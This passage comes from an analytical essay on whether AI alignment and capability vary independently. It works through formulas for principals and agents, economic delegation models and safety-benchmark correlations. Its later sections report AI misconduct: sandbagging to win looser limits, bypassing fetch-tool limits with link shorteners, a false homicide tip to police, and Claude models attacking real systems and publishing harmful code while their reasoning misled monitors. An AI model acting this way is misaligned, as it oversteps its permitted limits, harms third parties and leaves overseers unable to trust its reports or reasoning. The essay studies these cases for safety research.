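| 0.29 to 0.74 | Coast or hill | 0 or 1 | 1.46 to 4 |
| 0.03 to 0.29 | Hill or motorway | 1 or 2 | 4 to 5.46 |
| Below 0.03 | Motorway | 2 | Above 5.46 |

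The formula is correct throughout but much too pessimistic. Its advantages are that it works for any number of outcomes and needs only a few summary figures.

The limit is a sum because it allows for the worst case at every step. In practice, the harm from misalignment and the harm from incapability may cancel out instead of adding up. If the car's preferences were the exact opposite of the passenger's and it failed completely at pursuing them, it would take the coast road and the passenger would have no regret, although the formula would give a limit of 7.66.

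### Multiplying the scores

None of these papers multiplies IA by IC, but we can test the idea with some arithmetic of our own. Put the passenger's result on a scale where the motorway is 0, the hill road 0.5 and the coast road 1. The extreme cases are then:

| IA | IC | Route taken | Passenger's result | IA × IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Coast | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Motorway | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Motorway | 0 | 0 |
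| 0 | 0 | Coast | 1 | 0 |

The product is wrong only in the last row, but the error affects every agent with opposed preferences. All of them score 0, although the most capable gives the passenger the worst route and the least capable gives the best. A principal who relied on the product would see no reason to prefer an incompetent hostile agent to a competent one, yet that preference was Bostrom's whole reason for limiting capability.

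When the preferences are identical, the principal's result on this scale is simply IC. When they are opposite, it is 1 − IC. One formula covers both cases:

result = (1 + (2IA − 1)(2IC − 1)) / 2

This is still a product, but its factors range from −1 to 1, so two negative factors give a positive result. It is exact when the agent's and the principal's preferences are identical or opposite, however many outcomes there are. If there are only two possible outcomes, their preferences must be identical or opposite unless the agent or the principal is indifferent.

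Between the extremes, the formula is only a guess. Our car has an IA of 0.5. If it takes the coast road, it gets 2 by its own utilities, so its IC is 0.5, and the passenger gets 3. If it tosses a coin between the hill road and the motorway, it still gets 2 on average, so its IC is again 0.5, but the passenger averages only 1.5. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases, equivalent to a payoff of 2. No formula based only on IA and IC could be right in both cases, because the passenger's payoff differs while IA and IC stay the same.

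The choice of formula also affects where capability starts to help. In the formula above, it helps only if IA is over 0.5, which is an odd threshold because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of preferences. Replacing 2IA − 1 with the correlation ρ would make the formula no less accurate at the extremes, but capability would start to help as soon as the preferences were positively correlated. The definitions of the scores don't determine which version to use.

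### An economic model with a product

Economists have a model in which something like alignment multiplies something like capability. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study a principal who hires an agent to find a project, as a company's board might rely on its managers. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which they describe as effective control over decisions. In this sense, whoever in effect makes the choice has control, whatever their preferences.

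At first all the projects look alike. Some would be so bad that anyone who knew nothing about them would rather do nothing, which is worth 0. With probability *e* the agent learns what every project is worth and recommends a favourite. A principal who has learned nothing approves it. The principal's own favourite would be worth *B*, and the agent's favourite is worth α*B* to the principal on average, where α measures how congruent their interests are. The principal therefore expects:

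*e* × α × *B*

If *B* is 100, *e* is 0.8 (an 80% chance that the agent finds out) and α is 0.5, the principal expects 40. Halving either *e* or α would halve this.

The product depends on the assumption that an informed agent with different interests is useless to the principal but harmless. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering. One is worth *B* to the principal and the other is worth nothing, and α is the probability that the principal and agent prefer the same project. When they prefer different projects, the principal gets 0, the same as from doing nothing.

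Suppose instead that a bad match cost the principal *L*. The expected payoff from approving whatever the agent recommends would become:

*e* × (α*B* − (1 − α)*L*)

If *L* equals *B*, this is *e*(2α − 1)*B*. When α is below 0.5, 2α − 1 is negative, and a better-informed agent does more damage. The signed formula for the car has the same structure. Whether a plain product is right therefore depends on whether a misaligned agent can do harm.

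A principal who could lose money would not approve every recommendation. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) studies a principal who can either act alone or delegate to an agent with private information. In its model, the principal's payoff from delegating can strictly fall when the agent becomes better informed. But the paper also proves that a better-informed agent never leaves the principal worse off if the principal makes the best choice about whether to delegate, because acting alone is worth as much as before. Greater capability is therefore dangerous mainly to principals who misjudge the agent or can't take the decision back from it.

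Nor is capability a fixed trait in Aghion and Tirole's model. The agent chooses how hard to investigate. If the principal has a probability *E* of becoming informed and overruling the agent, the agent's own gain from learning about the projects shrinks in proportion to 1 − *E*, so closer supervision makes the agent less diligent. The principal's expected payoff before the cost of their own research is:

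*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The agent's knowledge and congruence matter only when the principal is uninformed. A principal who always found out the facts would need neither.

### Is perfect control necessary or sufficient?

Sourbut and colleagues describe solving the problems of alignment and capability as, in general, "both necessary *and* sufficient" for good outcomes. They don't claim that control is a product. Their claim covers four problems, because they also score how well the agents work together. Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to the interests of the whole group. Collective capability measures how much of the possible gain from cooperating the agents secure.

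Individual control is not sufficient for good outcomes for the principals. The proof uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if neither does. If only one cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 1. An agent that perfectly serves its own principal won't cooperate, because its principal gets more that way whatever the other agent does. Each principal therefore gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 and 0.01 closer to 0 can make the loss arbitrarily close to total, even though individual alignment (IA) and individual capability (IC) are both 1 for each agent.

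The problem can remain even when the agents want almost the same thing. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, except that whoever named it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. Both would like the sums to be high, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only stable result is that both name the minimum. As the number of possible sums grows, the travellers' preferences over outcomes become almost identical, but they still lose nearly all the money they could have had.

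Small mistakes can also do more damage when several agents interact. Suppose two delivery robots can each go to a depot, go to a kiosk or stay at home. If both go to the depot, each gets a payoff of 100. If one goes to the kiosk, the other gets 1 at the depot, 0.9 at the kiosk and 0 at home. When both go to the kiosk, each has an IC of 0.9, because it gets 90% of the most it could have got given the other's choice. But together they lose more than 99% of the available payoff, whereas an agent acting alone with an IC of 0.9 would lose only 10%.

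Perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities, individual and collective, don't guarantee that the principals' total welfare is as high as possible. Suppose only one of two passengers can have an empty motorway, which would be worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second. Each car shares its passenger's preferences exactly, but the first car records the motorway as worth 1 and the second as worth 4. Individual alignment ignores differences of scale, so both cars get a perfect score of 1. If they cooperate perfectly to maximise the total of their own utilities, they give the motorway to the second passenger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the result in such cases is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For it to maximise the principals' total welfare as well, the agents' utilities must have the right relative scale.

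The claim that high alignment and capability scores are necessary for a good outcome is harder to defend, because low scores allow bad outcomes but don't guarantee them. The hostile, incompetent car takes the passenger exactly where they want to go. So does a capable car that values the coast road, hill road and motorway at 3, 1 and 2, although its IA is only 0.5.

A principal sometimes benefits from an agent whose beliefs differ from its own. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a president appoints a minister to find out which of two policies is right. A minister who shares the president's confident opinion has little reason to investigate. In the simplest version of the model, the president does at least as well by choosing the candidate least sure of the answer, because that candidate may gather more information. This difference in beliefs wouldn't be a failure of alignment on Christiano's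 definition. In the full model, it also has a drawback, since a minister with different beliefs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their claim by computer. They varied one of the four scores while keeping the other three at 0.9. For each value, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those scores might bring about, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with every score. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate when there are so few outcomes.

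An IA of 0.9 means a correlation of about 0.98, so whenever IA was one of the fixed scores, the agents wanted almost exactly what their principals wanted. Greater capability was therefore almost certain to help. In further runs, with up to about 1,000 outcomes, the researchers fixed the other scores at values from 0 to 1 and reported that the overall relationships were robust. This seems unlikely for capability when IA is 0, because agents with opposite preferences should do more harm as they become more capable.

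### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider when an imperfectly aligned agent is good enough. In their model, the principal is unsure about three things: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to. IC compares what an agent achieved with what that agent could have achieved, so it leaves out reach. For example, a car that can use only one road has an IC of 1.

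In one example, Alice has a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She can open it and take the contents or leave it closed and get nothing. Deciding alone, she would always open it and get 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, after he looks in another box and learns one value that hers does not contain. But his interests differ from hers. If he opens her box, he gets 4 more than she does half the time and 3 less the other half.

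| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her interests | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own interests | 1.92 |

Bob's information would raise Alice's expected payoff by 0.33 if he used it for her benefit, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should keep the decision. The scoring rule that Herrmann and colleagues use leads to the same conclusion. Bob might be worth trusting if he were slightly better informed or if his interests were slightly closer to Alice's.

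Trusting an agent with every possible decision is far more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues start from a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues about agents who share the principal's values. The principal should be willing to delegate any decision to such an agent only if they "totally trust" it, meaning that if they learned the agent expected some quantity to be at least a certain size, they would expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues also prove a further condition for cases where values may differ. Once the principal learned what the agent believed and wanted, they would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. This result assumes, among other technical conditions, that the principal might face a rich enough variety of decisions.

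A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can accept much more disagreement. Suppose a principal thinks rain is 50% likely and may get the chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The agent will put the chance of rain at 60% or 40%. The principal knows that the agent is much too cautious, because it always rains when the agent's figure is 60% and never when it is 40%. At a price of 0.5, the principal alone would expect to break even, while the agent would buy only when it was going to rain, for an average gain of 0.25. At other prices, the agent does at least as well as the principal alone. Yet the two still disagree if the ticket costs 0.9 and the agent's figure is 60%, since the principal, who knows it will rain, would want to buy, but the agent won't.

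Herrmann and colleagues isolate reach by giving Alice and Bob the same values and beliefs. Alice may face any of three boxes. She opens one with an average value of 2, is indifferent about opening one with an average of 0, and leaves the third closed. Bob may face any of these three or two better ones, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each box is equally likely, Alice expects 0.67 on her own and 1.90 through Bob. She would gain from delegating to him even if he charged a fee of 1.

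The paper scores Alice and Bob by the losses from their errors minus the gains from their good decisions, so lower is better. Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57. The score also counts a missed win as a loss. The third box contains −10, 2 or 3, and leaving it closed is sensible, but this still raises the score because the box might have held 2 or 3. The ordinary expected payoff is therefore also worth checking when the agent faces different problems from the principal.

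Even a hostile agent might be worth employing if the worst thing it could do were better for the principal than anything the principal could do alone. With an IA of 0 and an IC of 1, that agent would score 0 if the two were multiplied. Delegating to an agent with more options can also leave the principal worse off, since some of those options may be much worse.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that principals could learn whether to delegate by trying both options repeatedly and comparing the results. In their simulations, a standard learning method usually found the better choice when payoffs didn't vary too much. They note that this approach is less suitable when the stakes are high. It also assumes that the agent doesn't change its behaviour to influence what the principal learns.

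### When the agent can hide what it can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information and their own interests. In the paper, the designer of the rules knows neither what an AI wants nor what it can do. The AI can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake one it lacks.

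The paper's main examples use a simple model in which an AI orders supplies for a company. The right amount is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the AI knows what it is. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the order and the right amount. The AI prefers to order *b* more than the right amount, so *b* measures its misalignment. Its capability is the largest order it can place. The company can also forbid orders above some limit. If that limit is below the AI's capability, it has the same effect as reducing the capability to that limit.

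Raising the largest possible order *h* has two effects. It helps when the right amount is above *h*. It does harm when the right amount is slightly below *h*, because the AI uses the extra room to order too much. As long as *h* is greater than *b*, the company's expected payoff changes at a rate of:

(1 − *h*)² − *b*²

This is positive until *h* reaches 1 − *b* and negative after that. For an AI with a bias of 0.25, the company's average loss is:

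| Largest possible order | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 1.00 | 0.052 |

An AI with the same preferences can therefore be too weak or too strong for the company's purposes. In the signed formula, added capability switches between helping and hurting only when alignment changes sign. In this example it switches while alignment stays fixed, because the AI and the company agree that orders should be larger when needs are larger and disagree only about the last quarter.

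If the company knew the AI's capability and bias, it would set the limit at 1 − *b*. If it has to rely on a test, the AI may sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Suppose an AI able to order up to 0.8 has a bias of 0.22, and one able to order up to 1 has a bias of 0.30. The ideal limits would be 0.78 and 0.70, so the stronger AI would pretend to be the weaker one to get the looser limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, the test is worthless because the company can do no better than to set one limit for every AI.

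If bias falls with capability, the test lets the company do as well as if it had known each AI's capability and bias from the start. For example, an AI able to order up to 0.8 might have a bias of 0.30, and one able to order up to 1 might have a bias of 0.10. The ideal limits would then be 0.70 and 0.90. The stronger AI gets the looser limit, so it has no reason to hide its strength. The weaker one would also prefer the looser limit, which would let it order up to 0.8, but it can't pass the test. The value of measuring capability therefore depends on how capability and alignment are related across the AIs the company might be dealing with. These results apply to limits on the largest order and assume that an AI's capability determines its bias.

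In a second example, every AI is fully capable and the company is unsure of its bias. If the AI may order whatever it likes, the average loss is a sum:

average loss = (average bias)² + variance of the bias

The paper calls a low variance "interpretability" because research into how an AI works might make its designer less uncertain about the AI's goals. In this sum, a given reduction in variance is worth the same whatever the average bias.

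That changes when the company sets the best possible limit. The table gives the average loss when the bias is equally likely to be above or below its average by a certain amount.

| Average bias | Loss if the bias varies by ±0.2 | Loss if it varies by ±0.1 | Gain from lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0568 | 0.0549 | 0.0018 |
| 0.2 | 0.0436 | 0.0332 | 0.0104 |

Without a limit, the gain from lower uncertainty would have been 0.03 in both rows, but with one it is more than five times as large for the better-aligned AI. The company gives that AI more freedom, so what the AI does with it matters more. Alignment and interpretability have become complements: an improvement in either makes the other more valuable. If the average bias is large enough, lower uncertainty can even make things slightly worse. The limit already contains the most biased AIs, and the company would lose the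 chance of getting one with very little bias.

The principal may also be able to change what the AI has reason to do. Suppose the company knows the AI's bias and charges it 2*b* for each unit it orders. If the order is *a* and the right amount is θ, the AI's payoff becomes:

−(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ba* = −(*a* − θ)² − 2*b*θ − *b*²

The last two terms don't depend on the order, so the AI does best by ordering exactly the right amount. Its original preferences are as biased as before, but the company loses nothing. Bergemann and colleagues extend this to a company that doesn't know the bias and relies on a weaker AI that does. The weaker AI chooses the charges from a menu, and it may be biased too, within known bounds. The menu is designed so that if the weaker AI misreports the bias, the stronger one will sometimes be tempted into an extreme order that the weaker AI would hate, which makes telling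 the truth the weaker AI's best choice.

The charges work only if the AI cares about them in the way the model assumes and the company can attach them precisely to what the AI does. When both conditions hold, the harm from misalignment depends on the rules the company can set as well as on the AI's preferences and skill.

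## Whether alignment and capability vary independently in AI systems

The claim that alignment and capability are independent can mean three things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, among possible minds, almost any level of ability could go with almost any goal. Sourbut and colleagues claim that any level of one of their two scores should be possible at any level of the other. This is true by construction, because IA depends only on the utilities written into a game and IC on how the agent plays it. For example, anyone can write down a game in which a car has an IA of 0.2 and an IC of 0.9. The third claim, that the AI systems people actually train vary freely on both, is the only empirical one.

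Even if alignment and capability are separate properties that can occur in any combination, they may not vary independently in AI systems. A medical form records height and weight separately and would accept 2 metres and 40 kilograms, but tall people usually weigh more. Training could similarly link an AI system's aims to its abilities, since the data and computing power that improve its programming may also improve its understanding of what people want.

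### Safety scores that follow ability

If alignment and capability varied independently, a model's results on general capability tests would not predict its results on a good alignment test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how far this holds for 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. All the safety tests are scored so that higher means safer.

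| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
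| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so several safety tests tracked ability as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

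The negative correlations don't show independence either. A correlation of −66.8% is as strong as one of 66.8%, and means that the more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Discrim-Eval's 33.2% is closer to what independence would look like, but it could reflect either no relationship or a moderate one. If two rankings of 26 models were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation above 39% or below −39% about one time in twenty. Several of the models also came from the same families, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

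ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right thing to do, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely than tests of propensity (what a model tends to do) to measure general ability. They also caution against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with general ability.

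Tests of user preference, such as MT-Bench, are different because they can correlate strongly with capability even when alignment doesn't vary. If all 26 models had exactly the same preferences as their users, how well the users did would depend only on capability, so they would still prefer the more capable models' answers. The 78.7% correlation therefore shows that MT-Bench doesn't isolate alignment, but it doesn't show whether the models' aims improved with their abilities.

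These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models, which included Llama-3 70B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, are all far behind current systems, and developers have since changed how they train and test models.

### Harm from skill and harm from the lack of it

Some researchers use "alignment" in a sense that cannot vary independently of capability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes three ideals that share the name. Under "task reliability", an AI is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so any lack of skill is a lack of alignment. Under "takeover avoidance", an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, which is much closer to the preference part of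 control. "Social judiciousness" concerns whether an AI creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, whatever its developers intended.

The paper also distinguishes two sources of harm. Harm from misdirected competence comes from an AI that is very good at something, such as a system that pursues its own goals and resists correction. Harm from incompetence comes from an AI that is bad at something, and the paper's examples include predictive policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its training data. Failures of social judiciousness can be of either kind. For example, a chatbot may be dangerous because it is highly persuasive.

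Developers may have to accept more of one kind of harm to reduce another. For example, models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state false things. People worried about misinformation will want developers to fix this, but those worried about AI takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation might be better at scheming against its overseers or hiding its abilities in tests. Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal could unite the different uses of "alignment", since the same change can improve alignment in one sense and worsen it in another.

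This conclusion seems too strong. A single change often both helps and harms the same goal, as when a medicine cures an infection but damages the liver. More capability helps a principal if the agent shares their aims and harms them if it opposes those aims. Two researchers who want the same future could therefore disagree about reducing hallucinations because they differ on how likely it is that the model's aims are good. Jha and colleagues come close to this point when they note that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it a low priority must think it implausible.

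Even so, the distinction is useful for the question of independence because it suggests measuring how often a change that reduces hallucinations also improves the skills a scheming model would need. The paper proposes this measurement for future work and has no data on it. If the link turned out to be strong, developers could not reduce harm from incompetence without also increasing the harm a model with misdirected aims could do.

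Capability may not be a single quantity either. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more often than its GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test. Jha and colleagues use them to illustrate how training for better mathematics scores can go with more hallucination. A model that gets better at proofs but worse at getting facts right is hard to place on a single scale of capability, so the correlation between its alignment and its capability depends partly on which skills one counts.

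### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the two kinds of failure in the pattern of a model's errors. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two cars are meant to stop at a beach. One always stops 3 km past it. The other stops 3 km short half the time and 3 km past it the other half. The average squared error is 9 km² for both cars. The first car's error is all bias, because it always misses in the same way. The second car's average position is at the beach, so its error is all variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first car and 1 for the second.

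The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

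Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If bias² fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, while the share from variance would rise from a third to a half.

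A simpler experiment comes closer to separating an objective from the skill of pursuing it. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that larger networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it coherently over many steps. If they are right, the two parts were distinct but not independent in this experiment, because increasing size improved both at different rates.

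According to the paper, advanced AI systems working on hard tasks are likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But the experiments used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers think the objective was not misspecified to any meaningful extent. They worry that if developers train a system on a badly specified objective, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as greater capability reduced the others. The findings are therefore weak evidence about a car whose developers reward only speed.

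Bias is also an imperfect proxy for misalignment, although the paper describes errors dominated by bias as systematic misalignment. A model with a false belief about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time. In Christiano's terms, that is a mistake, which an aligned assistant can make. Conversely, a model whose aim never changes can still produce scattered results. The table shows this for a question with four options, using the squared difference between the model's choice and the right answer, one of the error measures the researchers tried.

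| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Knows the answer and picks one of the other three at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Knows nothing and guesses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The model in the middle row always aims to underperform, yet a third of its error counts as incoherence. Half the error of a model that knows nothing counts as bias, although it isn't aiming at anything wrong. A researcher therefore needs more than the shares of bias and incoherence to tell whether a model has the wrong aim or is guessing badly.

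Whether variance belongs to capability depends on what varies. If a car is headed for the beach and its misses scatter around it, its aim is stable but its execution is poor, so the scatter lowers its capability. Combining several attempts reduces this kind of error. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

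In other cases the aim itself may vary. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. The question has no obviously right answer against which to measure a loss of skill. If the model would resist disconnection in some runs and accept it in others, it has no single utility function to put into the formula for IA, and reporting it as aligned but clumsy would be misleading. Variance counts as a lack of capability only if there is some other reason to think the model has the same aim each time.

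### Capabilities and propensities in risk assessment

People who assess the risks of AI often distinguish capabilities from propensities but don't always measure them separately. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI requires developers to assess loss of control as a systemic risk, and the review aimed to establish how good the evidence for that risk was. Three of its authors rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings were likely to hold outside the experiment.

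They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties: strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation. They judged it "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. Two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers, had conflicting results, so they called the evidence speculative. These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. No study gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

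The list mixes the two parts of the decomposition. Persuasion and autonomous replication depend mainly on what a system can do, while self-preservation depends mainly on what it is inclined to do. Strategic deception requires both the ability to mislead people and the disposition to do so, and a single rating can't show which of the two is better established. The review also doesn't model how the properties combine, so readers can't tell from it how worried to be about a system that has the skills for a takeover but no inclination to attempt one.

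Uuk and colleagues also leave out some ways of losing control that don't require an AI to have a bad propensity. Using a distinction from the International AI Safety Report, they assess only active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight, and not passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because they trust AI systems or face competition. Passive loss of control could become more likely as systems become more capable and trustworthy, since people would have more reason to rely on them.

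Tests of propensity can also measure capability unintentionally. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to specific capabilities. In one of its examples, a user asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. A model might give a dangerous answer because it doesn't care what happens to the user, or because it is mistaken about the dose. If the test records only whether the model did the right thing, the model fails in either case.

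A model may also fail because it misunderstands the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

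A more capable model may be better at working out what a safety test is measuring, and so get a better score without any change in its aims. Two models with identical aims could then appear differently aligned, and part of any measured correlation between alignment and capability would come from the test.

Developers nevertheless base decisions on such tests. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. A company might shelve a new model because it often strays beyond its authorised tasks in these tests, regardless of whether it is capable enough to be useful. But this behaviour isn't clearly a failure of either alignment or capability. A model may stray because it gives no weight to the limits of its task or because it can't identify them.

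### A false tip to the police

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are ambiguous in the same way. The company found that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

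Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions prohibited several things, including logging in, buying anything and giving personal data, but not filling in and submitting forms. In a Philadelphia police form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

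Haiku may not have understood that detectives might read what it wrote, and may have treated the form as a place for sample text, as a programmer does when testing a website. Or it may have understood this but given it no weight compared with finishing the task. The false sentence fits both explanations. Running the task again with a note on the page saying that detectives follow up every tip could help separate them. If Haiku then left the form alone, it probably hadn't understood the first time, like the assistant who switches to oranges on learning that the principal prefers them. If it still sent the tip, the problem would look more like one of motive.

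The workarounds need a similar test. A model that hits a limit in its fetching tool might take it for a technical fault and look for a way around it, which is often what a user would want. If the model still used a link shortener after someone told it the limit was deliberate, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic had run experiments of this kind on more serious incidents, which it assessed in September 2026. The Claude models in these incidents were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

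In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. The company later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed.

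The results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, which suggests that it failed partly because it misunderstood what it was permitted to do. But it almost never questioned its assumption or tried to check it, which Anthropic called reckless.

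Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that Python programmers use to share and download software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

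A small calculation shows why this points towards motive. Suppose that, by a model's own values, finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company is worth −100. The model should stop once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the company is real. If the attack is worth only −1.1, it should continue until it is about 91% sure that the company is real. A model that admits it may be doing real harm and still continues behaves as though the harm matters little to it. This inference assumes that the model's stated doubts match its beliefs, and Anthropic found weak signs in the model's internal activity that they sometimes did not.

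Mythos 5 was able to read the evidence. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been. During the incident, the model interpreted the signs in a way that let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and distinguishes it from recklessness, the willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

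Biased reasoning is hard to place in the two-part decomposition. In Christiano's version, a false belief about the world is a failure of competence and is not evidence about motives. Here the false belief seems to have depended on what the model was trying to do. A driver who wants to get home may decide that a warning light is faulty but would judge the same light correctly in someone else's car, so more skill at reading warning lights wouldn't help much. Honest mistakes should sometimes get in the way of the task, so a series of mistakes that all favour continuing it is evidence about the model's aim.

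Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A false belief that keeps a model from abandoning its plan can also make the plan look innocent to an observer.

### Similar ability, different conduct

The incidents provide one rough comparison, between Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model of about the same capability that also broke into outside systems. The research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a full replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. The two runs suggest that similarly capable models can differ in their attitudes to harm, though probably by less than these runs alone imply. When the researchers restarted the research model, it continued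 the attack in most of the new runs, so its earlier decision to stop may have been partly luck.

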